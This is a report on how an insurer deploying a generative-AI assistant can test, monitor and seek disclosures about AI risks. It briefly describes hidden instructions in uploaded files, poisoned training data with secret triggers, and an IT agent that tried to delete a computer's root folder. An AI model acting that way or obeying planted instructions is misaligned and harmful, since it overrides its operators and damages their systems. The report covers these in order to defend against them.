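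NPR reported the companies' replies in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026). Anthropic said that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it had found comparable results on the web interface. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's election answers. If so, the figure for Copilot may already be too high.

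Anthropic's objection is reasonable, because a company's public chat product may add instructions, web search and links to official voting information that a request through the developer interface doesn't receive. The nonprofit's answer would settle the matter if it included separate counts for the two interfaces. The comparison needn't be large. If the true error rate were one in three on one interface and one in five on the other, about 170 questions through each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

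The insurer's assistant uses the developer interface, not the public chatbot a voter would use. If the missing safeguards do explain the errors, the worse figure is more relevant to the insurer, which would have to supply the safeguards itself. An employee who tried the public chatbot and liked its answers would not have tested the product the insurer uses.

The insurer should therefore run its tests through the same interface its customers use, with the same account, model version, instructions, document search and filters. Differences are easy to overlook. For example, a tester signed in as staff may be able to see documents that customers can't, and a test copy of the assistant may be using last month's policy wordings.

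### Singapore's assurance pilot

In 2025, Singapore tried testing complete applications on a larger scale. Its regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, ran the Global AI Assurance Pilot with the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit the regulator had set up. The pilot paired 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The organisations came from ten industries, including health care and finance. Their applications included tools that summarised documents or searched them to answer questions.

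The first difficulty was deciding what to test, because a general list of risks was little help until the organisation and its tester had worked out which failures mattered in that application. They then found that nobody had suitable test data. They had to create realistic cases, unusual cases and attacks, often with help from AI. An insurer, for example, has thousands of old claims, but very few will contain a hidden instruction or a deliberately misleading photograph.

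Testing only the final output also proved limiting. The foundation's 2025 report on the pilot recommends checking intermediate steps in the software, to find the cause of a failure and to gain more confidence in a pass. The insurer, for example, checks which files its search tool retrieves. People couldn't mark everything, so judge models were necessary, but these models needed careful design and regular comparison with human marks.

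The pilot is useful evidence about the work involved in testing, but weak evidence about whether testing reduces harm, because the participants volunteered and there was no comparison group of similar untested applications. Singapore followed it in July 2025 with the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, an ongoing programme that also covers AI agents and risks such as data leakage and prompt injection.

### Missing controls for AI agents

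An agent is an AI system that carries out several steps towards a goal, using tools such as databases or email. Agents are harder to control than systems that only answer questions, partly because their mistakes accumulate. If errors are independent, an agent that gets each of ten steps right 95% of the time will get all ten right only about 60% of the time.

For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 developers of agent products at IBM, each from a different product team. Each developer took one risk and listed its possible causes and consequences, then the controls meant to prevent the causes or limit the consequences. For the insurer's claims queue, the risk might be that a hidden instruction moves a false emergency to the top. A rule that only the customer's own form can make a claim urgent would help prevent this. Having a handler phone the customer before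 sending an emergency repair crew would limit the consequences.

The developers often couldn't complete the exercise with controls they trusted:

| Difficulty | Developers who raised it |
|---|---|
| Mitigation added engineering work | 22 of 35 |
| Controls were themselves inconsistent | 17 of 35 |
| Some risks came from components other teams had built, or seemed to be someone else's job | 15 of 35 |
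| Mature controls did not exist yet | 13 of 35 |
| Good ways to assess the risk were lacking | 10 of 35 |

Controls are especially hard to test when they behave inconsistently. Many teams used another language model to check the agent's work, and that model could also fail unpredictably. One developer said of this approach, "you are introducing another point of failure". Another developer, whose team had used a disclaimer about possible mistakes as a control, called it "a crappy solution". It is easy to test whether a disclaimer appears, but that test doesn't measure whether anyone made a better decision after reading it.

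The controls that developers did trust tended to limit the agent's autonomy. They restricted its tools, required a person to approve risky actions or replaced free planning with a fixed sequence of steps. In one case, a cybersecurity team had flagged an IT agent for trying to find and delete a computer's root folder, which contains all its other files. An agent without permission to delete files can't do that, whatever it plans, but it also can't delete files that someone wants removed. Twelve of the developers described this kind of trade-off between safety and performance.

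These counts include only the problems developers brought up in interviews, so the number who had each problem could be higher. All the participants worked at IBM and had already tried to address the risks of agents. The company also had an AI ethics board and software for governing AI. I expect a small insurer building its first agent to have fewer controls than these teams, though the interviews can't confirm that.

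### NIST's review of monitoring

Similar complaints came up in a wider review that NIST published in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, drew on 87 papers and three workshops held in 2025, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. They sort monitoring into six categories, which a deployer can use to look for gaps. The insurer's version might be:

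| NIST's category | What the insurer could monitor |
|---|---|
| Functionality | The share of letters with an unsupported statement |
| Operations | How often document search fails or times out |
| Human factors | The share of planted errors that staff catch |
| Security | Uploaded files that contain hidden instructions |
| Compliance | Whether the insurer deletes old conversations on schedule |
| Large-scale impacts | Whether households with emergencies get help sooner than before |

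Most companies probably find the second row easiest, because they have monitored ordinary software this way for years. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the material from the papers. Rao and colleagues suggest this may mean that researchers have neglected them. That fits the insurer's experience, since it can buy software that reports every failed search but needs a person to invent the errors for the letters.

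The workshop participants said they lacked trusted standards for monitoring, and often couldn't tell what to measure or what to do when a measurement looked wrong. Some said they struggled to keep up with vendors' rapid releases and check new features before staff used them. Others couldn't see what outside applications did with their data, or which AI tools employees were using on personal accounts. A monthly test of the insurer's assistant would not detect a claims handler pasting a customer's medical report into a chatbot at home.

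Monitoring can also create a privacy risk. To find unsupported statements, the insurer has to keep letters and let people read them, and those letters may describe burglaries, injuries and debts. It could limit the risk by keeping only the sampled letters, replacing names before the letters are marked, and deleting the text once the result is final. But it would then have less to examine if a customer complained a year later.

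NIST's *New Report*, a summary on the agency's website, lists how often to monitor among the open questions. Rao and colleagues collected problems and opinions, but did not measure how common each problem is or test any solutions. Their review therefore supports having a monitoring plan, but it can't give the insurer a schedule or a threshold.

### What complaints reveal

Participants in NIST's workshops also worried that incident monitoring depends too heavily on what makes the news. Complaints from ordinary users are a broader source. In *Towards Trustworthy AI*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2025) collected 4,438 Reddit posts and 48,797 comments about seven chatbots from November 2022 to June 2025. They used a language model to sort the problems users described into the seven characteristics of trustworthy AI in NIST's general framework. The model's categories matched human labels for 87% of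 a sample of 200.

| Characteristic | Share of reported problems |
|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | 58.4% |
| Accountable and transparent | 16.4% |
| Secure and resilient | 9.3% |
| Safe | 6.4% |
| Fair | 4.5% |
| Privacy-enhanced | 3.9% |
| Explainable and interpretable | 1.2% |

The details are often more useful than the totals. One user with cancer was hurt by an answer implying that a better diet and more exercise might have prevented it. A developer would not have learned about that answer from a benchmark score, but a tester could now write twenty similar questions. Users of three of the chatbots also said the companies never replied to their feedback. A deployer could check in an afternoon whether its own users get replies.

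The categories need careful reading. Claude attracted an unusually large share of complaints under "secure and resilient", but many of those concerned outages and disruption rather than break-ins. The researchers class as prompt injection one user's observation that Gemini will eventually agree that eggs are a dairy product if someone keeps insisting. That is a real weakness, but it is very different from an instruction hidden in a repair estimate.

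These shares are not failure rates. ChatGPT accounted for 8,561 of the 18,863 reports about validity and reliability, which could reflect its popularity as much as its quality. People notice when an answer is wrong but usually can't tell when a system has shown their address to someone else, so the low figure for privacy doesn't mean that leaks are rare. Li and colleagues make a similar point about problems that users can't readily see.

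The number of complaints an organisation receives is

complaints = uses × failure rate × share of failures noticed × share of those reported.

Suppose customers ask the insurer's assistant 10,000 questions in a month and it gets 1% of them wrong. If customers notice 40 of the 100 errors and report a quarter of those, the insurer receives ten complaints. If it receives twenty the next month, the assistant may be making twice as many errors, or customers may be reporting a larger share of them because the insurer moved the "report a problem" button to the top of the page.

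Complaints give only a lower limit on the error rate, even when the number of uses is known. In this example, ten confirmed errors in 10,000 answers show that at least 0.1% were wrong, but the true rate is 1%. The limit is probably furthest below the true rate for the harms that are hardest to see. The family whose flooded house is at the bottom of the queue may complain about the wait, but they won't report that the assistant undervalued their English.

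Usually only the provider of a public chatbot can count its uses. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes an analysis of 250,000 Claude conversations from a single week. About 0.51% of US conversations concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked whom or what to vote for. The second figure is imprecise because it represents at most about 25 conversations. People outside the company could not have calculated either figure from Reddit posts.

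The insurer has the logs of its own assistant, so it can count the questions, draw a random sample and mark the answers, including those nobody complained about. The insurer can also add each confirmed complaint to the fixed set of past cases, so that the next version of the assistant has to answer the same question correctly.

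## Risks whose deciding evidence the provider holds

The insurer can sample its own logs to find out how often its assistant misstates a policy, but it has no record of where the provider got its training data, which tests the model failed before release, or how long the provider keeps customers' prompts. NIST describes "a lack of visibility into GAI training data", yet its profile recommends checking that data for bias, privacy violations, copyright infringement, obscenity, extremism and weapons information, and measuring the energy and water that training uses. If the model is hosted, only the provider can do most of these checks and measurements.

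### The twelve categories

The table sorts NIST's categories by who holds the deciding evidence. A category is "reached" if the insurer can gather that evidence itself, "partly" reached if someone else holds an important part of it, and "not reached" if the nearest outside test is barely relevant to the question.

| Category | Placement | Question for the deployer | Record that would answer it | Who holds it | Nearest outside test | What the test leaves open |
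|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | Reached | How often does the assistant misstate a policy? | A marked sample of real answers | Insurer | Monthly sample checked against policies | Subjects missing from the sample |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Reached | Does the assistant threaten customers or encourage self-harm? | Conversation logs and attack results | Insurer | Random sample and attack prompts | Attacks nobody has tried |
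| Human-AI configuration | Reached | Do staff catch wrong letters? | Results for planted errors | Insurer | Planted errors | Customers who trust the assistant too much |
| Data privacy | Partly | Who can see customers' data, and whose data trained the model? | Access logs, prompt storage records and a list of training data | Insurer and provider | Invented claimants and random codes | How long the provider keeps prompts; whether one person's data was in training |
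| Harmful bias or homogenisation | Partly | Do similar claims get similar treatment, here and elsewhere? | Decisions on matched cases | Insurer and its rivals | Paired test | Whether rivals' systems turn away the same people |
| Information integrity | Partly | Could the model's output mislead the public? | Published text and reports of misuse | Insurer and provider | Fact checks on the insurer's own publications | Disinformation that others make with the same model |
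| Information security | Partly | Can an attacker control the assistant or tamper with the model? | Attack results, data history and the provider's access logs | Insurer and provider | Hidden instructions in test documents | Poisoned training data |
| Intellectual property | Partly | Do letters copy protected text, and did the provider acquire its training texts lawfully? | Comparison texts, licences, receipts and download records | Insurer and provider | Copied-text filter and extraction test | How the provider got the texts |
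| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Partly | Does an image tool block abusive images, and did it train on any? | Filter results and scans of training images | Deployer and provider | Lawful requests that the filter should block | Images that testers may not request; the training set |
| CBRN information or capabilities | Not reached | How much could the model help someone build a weapon? | Expert tests with safeguards off | Provider | Harmless requests that should trigger a refusal | What the model could do without safeguards |
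| Environmental impacts | Not reached | How much energy and water do training and use consume? | Meter readings and usage totals | Provider and its data centres | Count of the insurer's own requests | Consumption per request, and all of training |
| Value chain and component integration | Not reached | What is the model built from, and who checked it? | Component lists and suppliers' records | Provider and its suppliers | Comparison with a reference model | Where the data and components came from |

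Some of these placements are debatable. Dangerous content counts as reached by the controls even though a new attack may succeed, because the provider's records couldn't rule that out either. Bias would count as reached if the category covered only the insurer's own queue, but it also includes homogenisation, for which the missing evidence lies more with other insurers than with the provider.

Intellectual property is the hardest category to classify. An engineer with a good filter for copied text might say that controls reach this risk, while a lawyer worried about pirated training data might say they don't reach it at all. Copied output and pirated training data are separate issues, so a deployer should record a result for each instead of averaging them.

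The insurer can list its own vendors and software, so the value chain category could arguably move up a level. But that list ends at the provider, and most of NIST's concerns in this category lie beyond the provider.

Downloading a model's weights would change few of these placements. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the full account of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Outside that group, Mozilla describes a Swiss public consortium that released its model's weights, data and training code, and the training data for OLMo 2 is also public. A deployer that cares most about training data could choose such a model if it is good enough for the job.

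### How much providers disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, measures how much providers publish about their models. It has 100 indicators, each worth one point. In the latest round, 34 cover what went into the model, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its use afterwards. For example, a provider can earn one point for disclosing its five largest sources of licensed data and another for disclosing the energy used in the final training run.

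*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies. Seven wrote their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six from public documents. Two researchers separately scored each indicator and agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores. The companies could then correct or add to the reports, which raised their scores by nearly ten points on average.

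| Round | Companies | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

Much of the rise in scores in 2024 came from a change of method. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) used only information that companies had already made public. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) used reports requested from developers, many of whom released new information in them.

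The 2025 decline is also hard to interpret, because the researchers kept only nine indicators unchanged and made several others stricter. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports also fell, from 74% the year before to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Some companies did withdraw information they had once published. OpenAI named its computing supplier in 2024 but not in 2025, and AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data.

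Companies disclosed least about the properties of their training data, such as its size, languages and subjects. They earned an average of 15% of the available points in this category, and eight of the 13 earned none. They averaged 25% for disclosing how people use the models and 26% for computing, which includes energy and water, but earned 75% for describing safeguards available to customers and others who build on the model. No company disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the benchmarks it reported, so a deployer comparing benchmark scores can't tell which models were trained on the questions.

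The total score is a poor guide for choosing a provider. Anthropic scored 46 and OpenAI 35, but only OpenAI earned the point for its data retention and deletion policy. (Wan and colleagues also print 43 for Anthropic, but 46 fits their average.) An insurer worried about customers' prompts should check the retention and deletion indicator instead of the total.

The index measures whether companies disclose information, not whether that information is true. A company that invented a plausible figure for its electricity use would earn the same point as one that measured its use. A company can also earn a point for information it doesn't have by naming the supplier that does. IBM's score of 95, the highest so far, is therefore good evidence that IBM answers the index's questions but much weaker evidence that its answers are correct.

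### Personal data and stored prompts

A claimant might ask the insurer whether the assistant's model was trained on their blog about an illness. If the model describes the illness correctly, that doesn't prove it was trained on the blog. NIST notes that models can correctly infer personal details that were never in their training data by combining information from different places. If the model gives no information about the claimant, that proves little too, because a single document has so little effect on a model. The provider could search its training data for the blog, but the insurer can't.

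When a customer asks a provider to delete a conversation, the provider might remove it from its logs, its data for future training, or both. Neither step changes a model already trained on the conversation. Wan and colleagues found that the privacy policies of Alibaba, Amazon, Google, Meta, xAI and others did not explain whether or how a deletion request affects training data. The random codes described earlier might reveal that a provider had trained on the insurer's prompts, but not that it had only stored them.

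A retention policy can also stop being accurate after a deployer has relied on it. In May 2025, a magistrate judge in The New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. In *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), OpenAI said it normally removed deleted chats from its systems within 30 days. The order affected most ChatGPT plans and business customers who used the API without a zero-data-retention agreement. OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended on 26 September 2025.

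An insurer that had promised customers their data would be deleted within 30 days could have broken that promise without changing its own system. Its assistant would have answered every test question as before. Only the court, the press or OpenAI could have told the insurer that the data was being kept longer.

### How Anthropic acquired its books

In the extraction tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced nearly all of a *Harry Potter* novel, but the researchers couldn't tell from this whether Anthropic had bought the book. A lawsuit by the novelist Andrea Bartz and two other writers revealed how Anthropic acquired millions of its books.

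Judge William Alsup's ruling of June 2025 described how Anthropic had downloaded millions of books from pirate libraries and had also bought printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned the pages. Alsup held that the company could train on the books it had bought, but "had no entitlement to use pirated copies for a central library", as quoted in JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026). The legal difference thus depended on how Anthropic had obtained the books, which download records and receipts would show.

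Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of 482,460 books, and to destroy the pirated files and its copies of them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic $1.5 Billion Copyright Pact Wins Judge’s Approval* (2025). Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports that another judge gave final approval in July 2026, but several appeals followed.

Litigation is slow and produces evidence only about providers somebody has sued, and a settlement can end a case before a trial brings out more. Destroying the files also doesn't remove anything from a model that has already trained on them. Still, the case suggests that deployers such as the insurer should ask where each large collection came from and what records the provider has of buying or licensing it. Asking only whether the provider trained on copyrighted books wouldn't distinguish a provider that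 bought them from one that pirated them.

### Energy and water

An outsider can estimate the energy used in training from the amount of computing:

energy = operations ÷ (chip speed × utilisation) × power per chip × overhead.

AI21 Labs disclosed in 2024 that training had taken 6 × 10²³ operations. If each chip could perform 3.12 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, achieved 40% of that speed in practice (its utilisation) and drew 0.4 kilowatts, and cooling and other losses (overhead) added another 20%, the training would have used about 640,000 kilowatt-hours. That is within the company's own range of 570,000 to 760,000.

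An outsider can use the formula to estimate energy use only if they know the number of operations, which most providers keep secret. Wan and colleagues note that developers disclose least about the models thought to have used the most computing. If an outsider's estimate of the operations is three times too high, the energy estimate will be three times too high as well.

Carbon emissions are even harder to compare than energy use, because they also depend on where the electricity came from. AI21 Labs gave a range of 2 to 300 tonnes for carbon, a 150-fold difference, although the top of its energy range was only a third higher than the bottom. Meta reported that training Llama 4 emitted 1,999 tonnes based on the local electricity supply, and zero after counting its purchases of renewable energy. Someone comparing providers would need to know which kind of figure each had published. NIST says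 there is no agreed method for estimating these impacts.

Outsiders can at least check whether a provider's figures are consistent. Meta also disclosed 7.38 million hours of computing on chips that draw up to 0.7 kilowatts. At full power, that is about 5.2 million kilowatt-hours. The 1,999 tonnes of reported emissions then work out to roughly 0.39 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, which is close to the US average. The two disclosures are therefore consistent, but they would also be consistent if Meta had understated the computing hours and calculated the emissions from them.

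Ten of the 13 companies in the index disclosed none of the main facts about environmental impact, so outsiders have nothing to check. Only IBM and Writer disclosed the energy and water used in the final training run. Some companies publish the impact of an average request, but outsiders can't calculate the total without the number of requests.

The insurer may not need a precise figure for its share of the training energy. Suppose training took 5 million kilowatt-hours and customers will send the model 10 billion requests before the provider retires it. Each request's share is then half a watt-hour, so the insurer's 120,000 questions a year account for 60 kilowatt-hours. If the total were 100 billion requests, they would account for 6 kilowatt-hours. The insurer can't tell which figure is closer, but both are tiny compared with the energy it uses to heat its offices. The uncertainty matters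 much more to a government planning its electricity supply.

### Weapons-related capability

When a model declines to answer a question about weapons, a deployer can't tell whether the model is incapable of answering or a safeguard blocked the answer. The provider can find out by switching off the safeguards and having specialists judge the answers, or by comparing how well novices do with and without the model.

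In 2024 NIST cited research in which models gave little more help with biological threats than a search engine did. That finding is out of date. By late 2025, according to Wan and colleagues, several companies had said they needed safeguards to reduce biological risks to an acceptable level before releasing a model. The public has to take much of this on trust, because only four of 13 companies published risk test results alongside their models and only three published evidence of how well their safeguards worked.

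Providers have a good reason not to publish all of this evidence, since the questions and answers in a realistic weapons test could themselves be dangerous. Deployers shouldn't try to fill the gap with their own tests. The insurer only needs to restrict its assistant to insurance, but a biotechnology company would have to ask its provider what the tests found and who ran them.

### Abusive images and poisoned data

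NIST cites a report that found hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse in several datasets commonly used to train generative AI. Testers can't check whether a model was trained on such images by asking it for one, because producing one may be a crime. An output also wouldn't prove that the model was trained on them, since NIST warns that capable models can produce abusive images even after training on clean data.

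The best available record of whether a model's training images included abuse images is the provider's scan of them against a list of digital fingerprints of known abuse images. A scan can miss images that aren't on the list, but it is far better evidence than anything a deployer could collect. If the insurer's marketing staff use an image generator, the insurer can ask the provider whether it ran such a scan and what it did about any matches.

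Poisoned data poses a different difficulty, because an attacker who plants material in a training set may be able to make the model misbehave only when an input contains a secret trigger. If the trigger is a sequence of three words from a 50,000-word vocabulary, there are 1.25 × 10¹⁴ possibilities, and trying them all at a thousand tests a second would take about 4,000 years. The insurer's monthly sample of 400 questions would almost certainly miss the trigger.

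The provider may not know about the poisoning either. It can record where its data came from and check that nobody has altered the files since, but a page may already have been poisoned when the provider copied it. NIST points out that training sets can be too large for people to vet. Access to the provider's records would therefore help the insurer less with poisoning than with prompt retention, where the provider can look up the answer.

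### Components further upstream

A provider also depends on other organisations' data, models, software and computers. *Lifting the Veil on Composition, Risks, and Mitigations* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reviewed research on the risks in this supply chain and found 218 papers on data, models, prompts and code, but only 11 on the platforms that host or run models and eight on the tools used to develop and deploy them. The lack of research is worrying because a flaw in a popular tool could affect many models at once.

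The provider's suppliers, or their suppliers, hold some of the deciding evidence. A provider that rents its computers needs figures from its cloud company to report its energy use. A provider that builds on another company's model may know as little about that model's training data as the insurer does. Only seven of the 13 companies in the index disclosed which other models theirs depended on.

If a provider tells the insurer "We don't know, but our supplier does", that answer is useful if the provider names the supplier. If the provider says "We have no evidence of a problem", that may mean only that nobody has asked the supplier.

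### The case for secrecy

Some of providers' reasons for withholding records are good. Google told the index's researchers that publishing details of its training data could help attackers poison it. An attacker who knows that a provider regularly copies a particular website knows where to plant false material. Google also argued that computing figures, combined with other details, "could give competitors an idea of our proprietary approach". Anthropic cited the need to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property on 27 of the 100 indicators.

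Providers also withhold evidence to protect privacy. Training sets and conversation logs contain information about people who never agreed to its publication, and letting any deployer check the data for leaks would itself expose that information. A less admirable motive is to avoid lawsuits. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright cases discourage companies from describing their training data, and that publishing risk tests could expose companies to claims from people their models harm.

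IBM's results show that a company can disclose a great deal and stay in business. Other providers might not be able to do the same, because IBM sells a small model mainly to companies that want reassurance, and its training methods may be worth less to rivals than those of the leading laboratories. But a provider that keeps secrets in one area can still be open in others. Google and Anthropic both disclosed how they protect their models' weights from theft, although both cited security as a reason for withholding other information.

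The case for secrecy is strongest for full datasets, detailed training methods and weapons tests, but weak for many of the facts a deployer needs. A provider can say how many days it keeps prompts, whether it bought the books it trained on, or whether it scanned its training images for known abuse without revealing its training methods. Google also cites the lack of an agreed way to measure environmental impact, which is a poor excuse for withholding a meter reading, since a provider could publish the reading and explain how it took it.

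Providers share some information with governments or selected testers but not with deployers. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly rely on confidential disclosure. Confidentiality protects trade secrets, but an insurer has to trust that whoever saw the records asked the questions it would have asked.

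### Controlling actions without knowing the model's history

Deployers may not need most of this information. In *Final Authority in AI Governance*, Wang (2026) argues that the organisation that authorises an AI system's action and bears the consequences should have the final say over it. The provider may understand the model best, but it doesn't know the insurer's contracts, customers or legal duties. Wang calls the danger of leaving such decisions to the provider "authority without consequence".

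In Wang's preferred scheme, the deployer checks each important action against its rules, records the assumptions behind it, obtains any necessary approval and keeps proof of the outcome. Before the insurer's assistant sends an emergency repair crew, for example, the software could confirm that the customer has cover, record which documents the assistant relied on, and ask a claims handler to approve the visit. These steps would stop many bad decisions without the insurer needing to know whether they came from poisoned data, a biased model or an ordinary mistake.

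The provider's knowledge is limited too. In its comments to NIST, CDT (2024), a US digital rights group, pointed out that someone assessing a general-purpose model can't see how a particular deployer will use or modify it. A résumé-screening tool has a high risk of discrimination and a low risk of encouraging self-harm, but both risks are unknown for the underlying model. Even if the provider disclosed all its records, it might still not know whether imperfect English puts a claim at the bottom of the insurer's queue.

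Wang accepts that providers often see dangers in the model itself before deployers do, and that they should have strong authority over whether to release the most capable models. The argument for controlling actions is also limited to harms that have to pass through something the deployer can block, such as a letter, a payment or a place in the queue. The provider had copied the books and used the electricity before the insurer became a customer. The insurer also sends the customer's details to the provider each time the assistant reads a claim, and a handler who later rejects the assistant's decision can't control how long the provider keeps them.

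## Disclosure, contracts, audits and technical proofs as substitutes

The insurer can at least ask its provider how long it keeps customers' details. The provider might answer with a published policy, a clause in a contract, an auditor's certificate or a cryptographic proof. All four could give the same figure of 30 days, but how much trust each deserves depends on who makes the statement, who can check it, and what happens if it is false.

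### Which disclosure duties apply now

The EU changed its AI Act timetable in July 2026, so older compliance guides may give the wrong dates. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the duties for many high-risk systems moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in certain regulated products to 2 August 2028. The dates for general-purpose models, the kind the insurer rents, did not change, according to the National Law Review.

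| Law | What the model's provider must do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, documentation | Give some facts to firms that build on the model, and more to authorities on request | In force since August 2025, with enforcement since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, public summary | Publish a summary of the training content | The same, but models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 |
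| California AB 2013 | Publish a high-level description of the training datasets | In force since January 2026; xAI is challenging it in court |
| California SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Meet similar duties and undergo annual independent audits | Takes effect at the start of 2027; audits begin in 2028 |

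The last three laws concern severe risks from the most powerful models, so the insurer will learn little from them about copied letters or stored prompts. California's SB 53 bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A company of that size could easily afford the fine. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois law as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers.

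### What the insurer receives under the EU rules

The AI Act gives information rights to "downstream providers", the firms that build AI systems on someone else's model. The insurer probably counts as one because it built its own assistant. If it had bought a finished assistant from a software company, that company would probably receive the documents instead.

The European Commission's *Annex XII* sets the legal minimum, which includes the model's intended tasks, its licence, and the type and origin of its training data. Providers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. The code's *Model Documentation Form* specifies who receives each item:

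| Subject | What the insurer receives | What authorities can request |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | A range, such as 100 to 500 billion parameters | For the EU's AI Office, the number to two significant figures |
| Origin of the training data | Ticked boxes, such as "web crawling" or "user data" | A description of how the provider obtained and selected the data |
| Cleaning of the data | A general description | The same description |
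| Illegal content, personal data and bias in the data | Nothing | A description of any methods for detecting or addressing them |
| Energy used in training | Nothing | A figure in megawatt-hours, if the provider can estimate it |
| Proof of which model it is | Nothing | A digital fingerprint or the address of the service |

The tick-boxes are not detailed enough to settle the insurer's question about books, because a provider that scanned books it had bought and one that downloaded pirated copies could both tick "data collected through other means".

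Authorities don't automatically receive their part of the form either. The provider must have the answers ready but hands them over only when the AI Office requests specific items that it strictly needs. The AI Office must keep those answers confidential, so they can help the insurer only if the authorities act on them.

The insurer can also ask its own questions. Under the European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025), a provider that has signed the code must normally reply within 14 days if the insurer needs the information to understand the model's capabilities and limits and to meet its own duties under the AI Act. The provider can still protect trade secrets. A question about how well the model handles imperfect English qualifies, but one about whether the provider paid for the books used to train it probably doesn't.

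### Public summaries of training data

Anyone can read a provider's public summary. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the summary must list large public datasets, name the programs that collected web pages, and list the top 10% of the domains they scraped. Smaller companies need to list only 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower.

Under these limits, a provider that scraped 20 million domains would list only 2 million, and a claimant's blog about an illness could easily be on one of the other 18 million. Pinsent Masons points to another gap. If a provider obtained a private dataset from a third party without a commercial licence from the rightsholders, it has to name the dataset only if its use is already public knowledge. Otherwise, a general description is enough.

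Providers were slow to publish even this much. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, found only five summaries by 12 January 2026. They developed 242 checks of whether a summary is clear and complete, and whether people can use it to exercise their rights. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a website that applies these checks, now lists 80 summaries, along with 46 models that appear to need a summary but for which the lab found none.

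| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus (Swiss AI Initiative) | A | A+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | C | D+ |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | D | F |

IBM had the highest score in the Transparency Index, but four of its Granite models are on the list of missing summaries. Either IBM answers researchers more readily than it publishes the required summaries, or its summaries are hard to find. The lab did have trouble finding several other companies' summaries.

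In August, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled, although the summary template asks for them. Most said they used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without giving the version, so readers couldn't look up which pages it contained. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" certain methods to filter out illegal content, so readers can't tell whether it did.

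The grades reflect the lab's reading of the law, and a poor grade doesn't establish that a provider broke the law. The lab can also detect omissions much more easily than false statements. A summary could accurately list 2 million domains but leave out a pirate library, and no reader would notice.

*California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024) requires some better disclosures, including whether a developer's datasets contain copyrighted material or personal information and whether the developer purchased or licensed the datasets. But a developer could truthfully answer "not purchased or licensed" for both public-domain novels and pirated ones.

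Crowell & Moring's *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* notes that California's training data disclosure law sets no penalties and that it's unclear which agency will enforce it. The first disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic were general, according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026).

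Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend it (PPC Land, 2026). An appeals court heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had not published a decision ten days later, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026).

### Who checks the EU disclosures

Under the EU rules, a provider that fails to publish its summary risks a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the European Commission can also evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine a company for refusing to provide information.

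Rules that the Commission adopted in July provide for access to models through APIs, the interfaces that other software uses, according to Sorainen (2026). With only an API, officials could run only outside tests and would be no better placed than the insurer to find out where a provider got its books. They would have to request the provider's records to find out.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office has few people for this work. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) reports that its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation of at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030.

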